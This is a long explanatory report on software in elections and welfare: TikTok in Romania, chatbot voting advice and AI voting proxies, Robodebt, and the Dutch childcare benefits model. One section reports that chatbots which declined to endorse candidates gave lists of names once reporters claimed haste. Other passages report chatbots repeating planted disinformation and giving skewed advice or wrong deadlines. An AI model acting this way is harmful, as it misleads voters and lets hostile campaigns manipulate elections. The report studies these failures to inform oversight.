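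The Commission's investigation of TikTok was still open in October 2026. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was still requesting information from the company and now also used evidence from later elections in Europe, according to Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*. TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but the Commission has not found that it broke the law.

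Two Romanian members of the European Parliament called this pace "unacceptably slow" in January 2026. By then Romanians had elected a president. The proceedings may have had some earlier effect, since the Commission says they led TikTok to detect and label political accounts better. The Commission can also order interim measures, which could take effect during a campaign.

### Remedies for a decision that no single output made

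A right to human review can help someone whom software has removed from a voter roll, but it would not have helped a Romanian who saw several Georgescu videos in one evening. Each recommendation was trivial, she could scroll past it, and she alone decided how to vote. A TikTok employee reviewing her feed would probably have found only videos similar to those she had already watched. The evidence of manipulation was in the pattern across millions of feeds, including who had paid, which accounts were fake and how often the app showed each candidate.

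TikTok held most of that data. The Digital Services Act provides for researcher access to platform data, but *The Great Data Standoff* describes continuing conflict over it. Without access, researchers must study the app from outside, for example by recording what it shows to test accounts. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content* found a partisan imbalance in the 2024 US campaign, but *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that results from such audits are hard to reproduce and soon out of date. Audits of this kind could hardly have settled the Romanian dispute in twelve days. If, during a campaign, platforms published how often they showed each candidate's videos and how many of the responses came from accounts they later removed, rivals and election officials could notice a suspicious rise before the vote.

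Labels on political advertising would address the strongest findings against Georgescu's campaign. Romania already required them, so the failure was in enforcement. Carrozzini writes that TikTok did not comply with Romanian requests to remove his content. The duty to disclose should depend on payment, because a rule that applies only when a candidate is named would miss an influencer paid to praise an unnamed "ideal candidate". The Venice Commission recommends that platforms disclose each advertisement's sponsor and the technique used to spread it.

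It also recommends rules, with independent audits, to stop platforms' algorithms from favouring particular candidates, and suggests that states may ban some automated or finely targeted paid advertising during campaigns. If the platform in the invented example had ignored responses from fake accounts, the video would have stopped at 1,000 viewers, and nobody would have had to judge its message. A broader limit, such as reducing the reach of all political videos, would also affect honest newcomers, who may have no other way to reach voters if broadcasters do not invite them to debates.

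These measures help only if authorities apply them early. The Venice Commission advises authorities to resolve complaints about campaign access before voting begins. An order to label or remove a video during the campaign still leaves the choice to the voters. By 6 December, the Romanian judges could protect that choice only by cancelling votes already cast.

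## Chatbots that advise voters and software that votes for them

In Romania, TikTok's software chose which campaign videos people saw, and voters drew their own conclusions. Voters can now ask software whom to vote for, and some proposals would let it cast the vote too. Simpler tools have offered voters guidance for years. In the weeks before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, 63% of eligible voters came across an online voting aid, 55% followed or heard about a debate, and 45% saw a manifesto, according to a survey of 4,948 people in van de Koppel's *Ervaringen van kiesgerechtigden bij de Tweede Kamerverkiezing 2025* (2026).

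### How a voting aid matches a voter to a party

The best-known Dutch voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, ask 30 questions and compare the answers with the parties' positions. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which its makers originally based on StemWijzer, does the same with a list of political statements, as Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) explain in *Fact check*. People work out each party's position in advance from its manifesto and other statements, so the software only has to count.

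In a simple version of such a rule, a party gets one point for every statement on which it agrees with the voter. Suppose a voter agrees with party A on 20 of 30 statements and with party B on 18, so A leads. She then marks three statements about housing as important, which makes them count double. B agrees with her on all three and A on none, so B now leads by 21 points to 20, although her answers have not changed.

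The people who choose the statements and the weights therefore influence the result. But because they publish their method, a voter who doubts the result can redo the count, and a party can object if the tool records its position wrongly. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes the output of these tools as information about where the parties stand and which ones fit the user best, not as voting advice (*AP warns*, 2025). A user who looks only at the party at the top may miss this difference.

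Voting aids attract more educated and politically interested people, who often know more about politics already (Erikson, 2026, *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*). Jianlong Zhu, a doctoral researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a user who does not understand ten of the Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements ends up clicking at random. A chatbot can explain unfamiliar terms on the spot. In Zhu's research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using one and to feel better informed afterwards, though feeling better informed does not mean they chose the party that best matched their views.

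### What a chatbot does instead

A chatbot such as ChatGPT generates an answer by predicting likely next words, based on its training text and sometimes on web pages it retrieves. It has no checked table of party positions and no fixed rule for comparing a voter with a party unless its developers add them. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the Dutch authority's research, said that the authority, the public and journalists cannot find out why a chatbot gives a certain answer.

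The Dutch radio station BNR had 47 employees ask four chatbots to name the one party to vote for if they wanted the Netherlands to do well. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* reports that ChatGPT named D66 in three-quarters of cases, while Grok usually named the VVD. Gemini's advice varied, partly with the user's chat history. The question contained no political opinion, so a voting aid would have had no basis for recommending a party.

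Some developers have tried to combine the two approaches. For Germany's federal election in February 2025, Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers built Wahl.Chat, which uses party manifestos to answer questions and tells the user when a party has not addressed a point. Schimpf acknowledges that a determined user can still push it towards biased answers. Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped develop a more limited chatbot, which explains the statements and difficult terms in Dutch election questions but leaves the choice to the voter. Researchers wrote its answers beforehand, so people remain responsible for every explanation.

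### The Dutch tests of 2025 and 2026

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French Le Chat before the election of 29 October 2025. Its staff used statements from StemWijzer and Kieskompas to construct profiles of voters whose opinions matched those of a particular party. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that there were 200 profiles for each party in parliament. The staff asked the chatbots to name the three best parties for each profile, then checked the answers against the party whose opinions it matched (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026).

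The chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives evidently rounded shares of 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot, the two parties' combined share was above 80%. The Christian Democrats (CDA), the farmers' party BBB and two smaller parties almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

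Erikson puts the number of parties at 15. If each had the same number of profiles, the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA would have been the right answer for about 13% of profiles. At least 43% of all first choices would then have wrongly named one of these two parties. Some of these errors may have named a party that agrees with the right one on many issues, but a voting aid is meant to tell such parties apart.

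The authority compares the effect to a vacuum cleaner. Progressive profiles mostly ended up with GroenLinks-PvdA and conservative ones with the PVV, while parties in the centre got almost nothing. Van der Burgt suggested that a system built on statistics will treat a large party on the right as a safe choice. Forecasters also expected the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA to win the most seats. Party size is a sensible basis for predicting how a stranger will vote, but a voter who asks for advice wants to know which party fits, and a guess based on size recommends parties because they are already popular.

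However, the chatbots surprisingly often recommended JA21, a fairly new right-wing party with less media coverage than its rivals, so size and coverage do not fully explain their recommendations.

In March 2026, the week before the Dutch municipal elections, the authority published a second test, this time of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot. When a chatbot gave a first choice, it named a local party in 1% of cases, although local parties had won 36% of the vote at the previous municipal elections, according to ANP's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP*. Local parties were not necessarily the best match for 36% of the test profiles. But Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies* reports that the chatbots could hardly name any actual local parties, which would have kept them from recommending most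 of them. The authority thinks the likely cause is that training data contains less information about local parties, and that this information is often out of date.

A test in Hungary suggests that new national parties can have the same problem. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group, wrote a fictional voter profile for each of the five parties with national lists in the 2026 election and ran each profile repeatedly through ChatGPT and Gemini. Given a detailed profile that matched the opposition party Tisza, ChatGPT failed to recommend the party in 90% of tests, according to Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections*. It recognised views close to those of Fidesz, Tisza's main rival, far more consistently. When the researchers asked for percentage matches, 96% of the two chatbots' responses included at least one party that was not on the ballot. The researchers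 found no sign that anyone had engineered the imbalance. Tisza rose only after 2024, so the training data may have contained little about it.

All three tests used invented voters. They measure how badly chatbots match opinions to parties, but not how many people followed the advice.

### Safeguards that give way

Chatbot companies rely largely on training their products not to endorse candidates. In the second Dutch test, the chatbots withheld advice in response to only 7% of requests. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters posed as three New York voters: a liberal concerned about abortion, an independent worried about the cost of living and a conservative opposed to gun regulations. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and Gemini all declined at first. When the reporters wrote that they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list,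 all but Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of names.

The reporters had asked for the most left-leaning candidates on abortion, so the chatbots were applying the user's standard, much as a voting aid does. This arguably makes the lists closer to search results than to endorsements. But the user had no published table to check the names against, and a voter in a hurry is unlikely to look for one. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, told NPR that a chatbot should explain where the candidates stand and show its sources, but not recommend anyone.

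If the advice is wrong, it is often unclear who could have it corrected. Before the Dutch municipal elections, several websites offered voting aids built on chatbots. Local politicians complained that the aids gave false information, and one site recommended parties that were not standing. On 13 March 2026 the interior minister, Heerma, answered questions about the aids from the MP Mirjam Bikker. In the exchange, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)* (2026), he acknowledged that no Dutch authority had the power to act against such tools. The government had until then kept out of the matter because it must stay neutral in elections. He advised parties that found mistakes to contact the provider. The maker of one of the sites, keus.nl, had already voluntarily taken it offline.

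The EU's AI Act classes systems used to influence how people vote as high-risk and sets stricter requirements for them, but Dutch legislators were still preparing the law needed to enforce it. Brazil's Superior Electoral Tribunal adopted a simpler rule in March 2026 that bans chatbots from giving any voting advice. Erikson objects that a complete ban also takes help away from people who find manifestos and voting aids difficult. She proposes independent audits with published results, and rules that require chatbots to disclose political advertising. Audits would be useful even under a ban because, as in NPR's test, a tool may decline the first request and comply with the third.

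### Wrong answers about how to vote

A wrong deadline can keep someone from voting, and the voter may find out only when it is too late, whereas a voter who gets poor advice about parties can still hear a different view before polling day. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November, Election Day, as the last day to request a mail ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the actual deadline, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*.

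The Michigan answer comes from a study by Innovating for the Public Good, a non-profit that put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained an error that could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The error rate varied widely between products. NPR reports that Claude was wrong or out of date on these questions one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If all seven tools answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

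Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may not have been active because the researchers had used its programming interface for part of the test. The non-profit said it had compared answers from that interface with those on the website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Other studies found much higher error rates. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested eight of them on election questions, and the British think tank Demos asked five services 75 questions during Scotland's 2026 election.

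| Test | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, United States | Clear factual error, all election questions | 5.1% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, United States | Wrong or outdated answer about voting logistics | 13.9% |
| Demos, Scotland | Factual error | 34.1% |
| Forum AI, United States | At least one factual error | almost 40% |

The tests used different questions and models, and longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If a chatbot gets each fact right 95% of the time, an answer with one fact is wrong 5% of the time, and an answer with ten facts contains at least one error about 40% of the time. For a voter who needs one date, the relevant error rate is the one for that date.

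### How many voters ask, and whether it changes their votes

In a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens before the October 2025 election, 10% said they were likely to ask an AI tool for advice about candidates, parties or election issues, and another 13% said they might (de León, Votta and colleagues, 2025). Among those aged 18 to 34, 17% were likely to ask, compared with 6% of those aged 55 and over. De León, Votta and colleagues extrapolate to roughly 1.8 million citizens, but that is a tenth of the whole population, including children. The number of voters likely to ask must be lower, although some respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they would.

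Erikson reports that before the British local elections of May 2026, one in seven voters told pollsters they were open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and almost 5% had already done so. In the United States, according to AFP, a National Conference on Citizenship survey found that two in five people had used AI tools to look for election information, a much broader category that includes people who only wanted to know when the polls opened.

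Erikson describes a study in which some Canadians and Americans changed how they planned to vote after talking with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular party. This is evidence that a company or government controlling a chatbot could try to use it to persuade voters, but it is weaker evidence about election results. People in an experiment agree to have the conversation, whereas a voter can close the window and hear the other side from friends, advertisements and debates. The study also concerned planned votes, and the secret ballot prevents researchers from checking how anyone voted.

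The number of users also limits the effect. If the leading candidate is ahead by 52 to 48 and one voter in ten consults a chatbot that favours the other side, the chatbot would have to win over 2 in every 100 voters to produce a tie. Only about 5 in every 100 voters both consult it and support the leader, so it would have to convert 38% of them. In a 50.5 to 49.5 race, converting 10% would be enough. Persuasion by chatbot is therefore a greater danger in a close race, or where many more people use the same product.

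Outsiders can also influence a chatbot's answers. Campaigns now write web pages for chatbots to pick up, a practice known as generative engine optimisation. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in Missouri, published a question-and-answer page about himself, and chatbots then began to connect his background with his policy goals. A hostile campaign can use the same method against an opponent. In October 2026 Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated an unfounded allegation of sexual misconduct against James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. The allegation bore the marks of Russian disinformation. When AFP tested the tools later, after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, they cited the fact-checkers.

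### From adviser to proxy

In *KI-Systeme und die individuelle Wahlentscheidung* (2021), Heesen, Bieber and colleagues observed that voting aids such as the Wahl-O-Mat still used little automation but could develop into learning systems, for example a "digital twin" of the voter. Proposals for "augmented democracy" go further and would let a personal software agent take part in public decisions on the citizen's behalf.

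A person would set up such a proxy by supplying information about her views, for example by answering questions or giving access to past conversations. When a proposal comes up, a language model uses that information and the proposal's text to predict how she would vote. The system then either shows her the prediction or submits it as her vote. To measure its accuracy, researchers can withhold some of a person's known answers, let the model predict them from the rest and count how many it gets right.

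Some online organisations that manage shared funds already let members delegate their votes to another account, which a program can operate. These votes are usually public, so a member can see what the delegate did and withdraw the delegation before the next vote. In a secret election, a voter could not check whether the software had voted as she wanted unless the system kept a record of her vote, which others might also obtain.

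Dutch voters may authorise someone to vote for them, and about 4% of eligible voters did so in October 2025. Van de Koppel found that 52% of proxies had received instructions about both party and candidate, and 31% about the party only. In about one case in ten, the voter had not passed on any choice beforehand. Dutch law thus already tolerates some votes in which another person may have made the choice. But a proxy is often a close relative, and a careless one usually miscasts only one vote. A single faulty language model could distort millions, which is the danger that the German judges saw in voting computers.

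### What proxy errors do to a 52 to 48 vote

Suppose 52 of 100 voters support side A and 48 support side B, and each voter hands their vote to a proxy that votes as they would 75% of the time. A receives 39 votes from its own supporters (75% of 52) and 12 from B's supporters whose proxies get it wrong (25% of 48). A still wins, 51 to 49, but its lead falls from four votes to two.

Now suppose that the proxies are right for 70% of A's supporters and 80% of B's. A receives 36.4 votes from its own supporters and 9.6 from B's, for a total of 46. B wins by 54 to 46, although most people wanted A.

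| Accuracy for A's supporters | Accuracy for B's supporters | Overall accuracy | Result, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 52 to 48 |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 51 to 49 |
| 70% | 80% | 74.8% | 46 to 54 |
| 80% | 70% | 75.2% | 56 to 44 |

The overall accuracy is almost the same in the last three rows, so a developer who published only that figure would give no warning of the reversal. If *p* is A's true share of the vote, *a* the accuracy for A's supporters and *b* the accuracy for B's, then A's share of the proxy vote is:

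**a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)**

When the two accuracies are equal and above 50%, errors shrink the majority but cannot reverse it in a large electorate. A small difference between the accuracies can reverse it. For example, if accuracy is 75% for B's supporters, A loses its majority when accuracy for A's supporters falls below about 73%.

In a small electorate, chance can reverse the result even when accuracy is the same for both sides. Among 1,000 voters, 75% accuracy gives A an expected 510 votes, but if the errors are independent, the total will typically vary by about 14 votes either way, and A would finish behind in about 22% of cases. With a million voters, a chance reversal would be practically impossible, but the reversal in the third row would remain.

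The result changes less when fewer voters delegate. If only a tenth of voters on each side used the proxies with 70% and 80% accuracy, A would still win by 51.4% to 48.6%. A would lose its majority once a third of the electorate delegated.

Voting software could realistically be more accurate for some parties' supporters than for others. In the Hungarian test, ChatGPT identified the right party for the Tisza profile only 10% of the time and did considerably better with Fidesz. The voters in that test were invented, and a proxy with years of a real person's answers should do better. But a model is likely to have less material about a new party than about an established one, and the second Dutch test found a similar disadvantage for local parties. The errors would then hurt challengers, who are supposed to have a chance in an election.

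### The case for delegation and the case against

A voter chooses a party every few years and has to accept its whole programme. A software proxy could vote on single questions, which hardly anyone has time to do themselves. If a parliament decided 500 proposals a year and a citizen needed 20 minutes to read each one, reading them all would take 167 hours. Even party manifestos contain too much information for some voters. Of the few Dutch voters who found them hard to understand, 56% blamed the quantity of information.

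Supporters can also compare an imperfect proxy with not voting at all, rather than with a perfect proxy. A person who stays home adds nothing to her side's total. A proxy that is right 75% of the time gives her side, on average, half a vote more than it gives the other. If non-voters differ politically from voters, and proxies are about equally accurate for both sides, adding the proxy votes could bring the result closer to what the whole population wants.

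A software proxy may not help many non-voters. In van de Koppel's survey, 38% of Dutch non-voters gave a lack of trust in politics as a reason and 21% a lack of interest. A proxy could more plausibly help the 15% who had been unable to choose and the 13% who had been travelling. The share of all eligible voters who think the Netherlands holds elections too often rose from 11% in 2023 to 36% in 2025, so many voters may not welcome a system that produces more votes, even if software casts them.

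Opponents object first that a vote should be personal and secret. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires a secret ballot, partly so that nobody can reward or punish people for how they vote. A proxy needs a detailed record of a person's political views to predict their vote, and anyone who holds that record can predict it as well as the software can. The German census judgment of 1983 concerned much less revealing profiles.

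A proxy also makes manipulation easier. Someone who wants to influence a human voter has to persuade her, but if she votes through a proxy, it may be enough to change the model or the web pages it reads. She might not notice, because she never sees the argument. Erikson points out that a chatbot's owner could promote particular parties, and that the US government could interfere in foreign elections through the American companies that own many of the popular chatbots. A country whose citizens voted through such a chatbot would depend on a foreign company to cast their votes as well as to inform them.

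The remaining objection is that voters would lose practice in judging. People often discover what they think by reading, arguing and changing their minds, and a prediction from last year's answers leaves that out. Zhu says voters should never delegate such an important decision to anyone, let alone a machine, but he considers chatbots promising for teaching people about politics. These positions are compatible because explanations can give voters more practice in judging, while a proxy removes the need to judge. It is uncertain how much ability people would lose, and some already vote out of habit.

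A compromise would have the software propose a vote and the person confirm it. The outcome then depends on how carefully people check. In the example with 70% and 80% accuracy, if voters on both sides corrected half of the errors, B would still win by 51 to 49. They would have to correct more than two-thirds of the errors for A to keep its majority. The outcome also depends on what happens when people don't respond. If a proposed vote counted unless the person objected, the software would in effect vote for everyone who ignored the message. If it counted only after the person confirmed it, ignoring the message would amount to abstaining, as staying at home does now.

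## Welfare debts raised by software in Australia and the Netherlands

A default that treats silence as agreement can create a debt as well as a vote. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government wrote to welfare recipients whose income records did not match. When people did not reply, software estimated their income and the government demanded money back. In the same years, Dutch officials reclaimed childcare benefit from tens of thousands of parents, some of whom a risk model had selected for checks. Both governments have since paid compensation.

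### How Robodebt turned a yearly total into a debt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the agency Centrelink reduces that fortnight's payment if they earned more than a set amount. Employers separately report each worker's earnings to the tax office. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two records for years before it began to raise debts directly from the comparison, under the scheme that Australians came to call Robodebt.

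barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the official inquiry's description of the procedure. The department told recipients to explain any difference between the records online. If a recipient did not reply, or agreed with the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given. Wherever the average exceeded the amount that the person could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. The department then deducted the money from current benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

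Australia's Social Security Act 1991 bases entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no income. In an invented example, a woman earns A$13,000 between July and December, loses her job, and receives a benefit from January to June. People on this benefit can earn A$150 a fortnight before it is reduced by 50 cents for each extra dollar. Her employer reports the A$13,000 as income for the whole financial year, which has 26 fortnights.

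| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings per fortnight after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | None, as she received no benefit | A$0 |
| Reduction after averaging | None, as she received no benefit | A$175 |

Her averaged earnings exceed the free amount by A$350, and the A$175 is half of that. Over 13 fortnights this makes a debt of A$2,275, or A$2,502.50 with the 10% penalty the department usually added. She declared her income correctly and owes nothing.

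The debt depends on the dates in the employer's report. If the employer had reported July to December, the software would have spread the A$13,000 over those 13 fortnights and found no overpayment. But employers only had to report the financial year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings, since the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

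Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone who is on benefit for two fortnights and earns A$600 in the first and nothing in the second should have their benefit reduced by A$225. Averaging counts A$300 of earnings in each fortnight and reduces the benefit by A$75 each time, or A$150 in total. An averaged figure therefore cannot establish whether a person owes money, or how much.

### From proving a debt to disproving one

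Before Robodebt, the department's officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest differences and the highest likelihood of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the difference remained unexplained, used their legal powers to get details from the employer. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week. It planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace.

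The department avoided this work by shifting the burden of proof. A government that claims a debt normally has to prove it, so a claim without payslips to support it would fail. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, and had to pay it if nobody could find the payslips.

People often did not have the payslips they needed. The department was asking about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want to tell an employer that they had been on benefit. The department also wrote to former recipients at old postal addresses or through online accounts that they no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Staff then left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have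 to respond online.

Recipients could make things worse by replying. Those who went online saw an employer's name and a yearly total, and might confirm them because both were correct. Nobody warned them that the software would then spread the total over the whole year. By 27 January 2017, the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed.

The government said it used averaging only as a last resort, after giving people a chance to supply better information. Recipients did have a duty to report their earnings and knew more about their own work than Centrelink did, and some had been overpaid. This justifies asking them about their earnings, but it does not make a missing answer evidence of what they earned, particularly since the department knew that most people had not responded in the pilots and it could still have asked the employers.

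In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, but staff still raised debts from averages of employers' totals when nobody replied. Putting officials back into the procedure would not have prevented the wrong debts unless they looked for evidence of fortnightly earnings instead of only confirming the average.

### Who knew that averaging was unlawful

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that officials had received legal warnings before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned that averaging income might not be consistent with the law.

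| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | A briefing told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law | By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet said that it needed no legislation and did not mention averaging |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Media and welfare groups reported demonstrably wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme, and an in-house lawyer wrote an advice supporting averaging as a last resort |
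| From 2017 | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled debts because averaging did not prove them | The department corrected those cases and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors wrote in a draft advice that the law did not permit averaging | The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

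Scott Morrison, the minister who signed the February 2015 briefing and later became prime minister, agreed that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary legislative change. Eleven days later, the proposal no longer included that change. A law permitting averaging would have retrospectively altered the terms on which people had received benefits years before, and the inquiry expected that members of parliament and the public would have opposed it. Parliament had set a rule based on actual fortnightly income, and officials replaced it with averaging without asking Parliament.

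The inquiry considered it "not credible" that anyone closely involved had thought the plan no longer required averaging or a new law. It also concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, could have stopped the scheme in 2017. Social Services first gave his office the new advice supporting averaging and withheld the 2014 warning. When he pressed for the warning, officials falsely told him that they had since changed the procedure. In April 2017 he reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited his report for years.

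Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either to prosecutors, because key admissions they made are not admissible in a criminal trial. SBS News' *Findings of serious corruption in Robodebt Scheme* reports that the commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. The commission was deciding whether six people's conduct at particular moments was corrupt, which is a narrower question than whether ministers should have noticed that their scheme was unlawful.

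### The courts and the compensation

People could appeal to the tribunal, but the debt notices did not explain how the software had calculated the amount. Those who won had only their own debts corrected. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made it easier for the department to ignore them in other cases.

Two recipients then went to the Federal Court. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging could not establish a debt. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. The second case, Amato, ended in November 2019 with a declaration that averaged income data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. That reasoning applies equally to human decision-makers and software.

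In a class action that followed, the judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or almost A$2,000 each, according to The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*. In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund this money and cancel the remaining debts. Someone who had paid at the end of 2016 had by then been without the money for more than three years. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the inquiry found the scheme had caused at least three known suicides.

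The government refunded every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, so an unknown number of people who really had been overpaid also got refunds. Because the department had acted on bad evidence, it could no longer recover even the valid debts.

The first settlement of the class action added A$112 million in compensation. Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, paid it out in 2022. More than half of the recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The victims' lawyers, Gordon Legal, appealed in September 2024 because the inquiry had uncovered new evidence of what officials knew.

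The government then agreed to pay another A$475 million, or about A$1,100 each if all 433,000 people shared it equally. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. He called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" and referred to "ministerial incompetence". Gordon Legal expects to start the payments before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. TRT World puts the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. The 2015 budget package that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

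### What Australia has legislated since

Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider one. Where agencies automate decisions, it said, people should have a clear route to a review and a plain explanation of the process, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules in the software. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted all 56 recommendations in full or in principle.

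A public consultation on the law ended in January 2025. By November 2026 the government had not announced when it would publish a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report from Australia. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements and require them to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The House of Representatives has not yet voted on the bill.

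Australia's Parliament has changed privacy law so that, from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the law must state in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially and directly informs, decisions that could significantly affect people (The Legal 500, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*, 2026). A Robodebt recipient could have learned from such a notice that software was involved, but not that it had averaged her income. The department could still have demanded payment.

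Other reforms aim at the officials who hid the legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says that the government has implemented the inquiry's recommendations on the budget process and how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. A bill described in iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* would let the Ombudsman's investigators inspect agencies' computer systems, including remotely. With that access, investigators would not have had to rely on officials to describe what the software did.

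Agencies continue to automate decisions. Since November 2025 an algorithm called the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much home care older Australians can receive, using information that human assessors collect. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research organisation, says the tool often underestimates people's needs and that assessors are not allowed to correct its result, according to Tin Tức. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Ombudsman is investigating complaints. An assessor who has seen at home that a person cannot climb the stairs has better evidence than Robodebt officers had, but cannot use it to change the outcome.

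Santow and Sacher (2026) criticised a bill on disability support for allowing automated decisions with few safeguards. They want the bill to specify which decisions are safe to automate and to provide for effective oversight and review.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The benefits office of the Dutch tax administration pays working parents part of their childcare costs in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to the money. From 2013 it used a self-learning model that gave applications a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand.

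One indicator in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The benefits office dropped this indicator in 2018, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that its use had been unlawful and discriminatory. The authority also found that in 2018 the office still held data on the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years earlier. It fined the tax administration €2.75 million. Dutch journalists reported in 2021 that a low income also raised an applicant's score.

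Amnesty International reported in the same year that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications were not told why the model had selected them. With the reason, an official could have asked for a missing invoice, or seen that there was nothing to investigate if the score had risen because the mother was Moroccan. Without it, the official knew only that the software rated the family as risky, which could only make the official more suspicious, and automation bias may have added to this.

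A model trained on earlier checks can also repeat officials' past choices about whom to check. Suppose 5% of applications contain an error in each of two groups of 10,000 families, and officials check 20% of the first group and 5% of the second. They will find 100 errors in the first group and 25 in the second. A model trained on errors per family, instead of errors per file checked, would rate the first group as four times as risky, although both groups have the same error rate.

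Most of the harm occurred after selection. The office could stop payments during a check. As in Australia, the burden of proof fell on the citizen. Parents had to prove they were entitled to the benefit, often without being able to find out which document was missing. They also had to show that they had paid their own share of the costs, and for years officials reclaimed the whole benefit if any of that share was missing.

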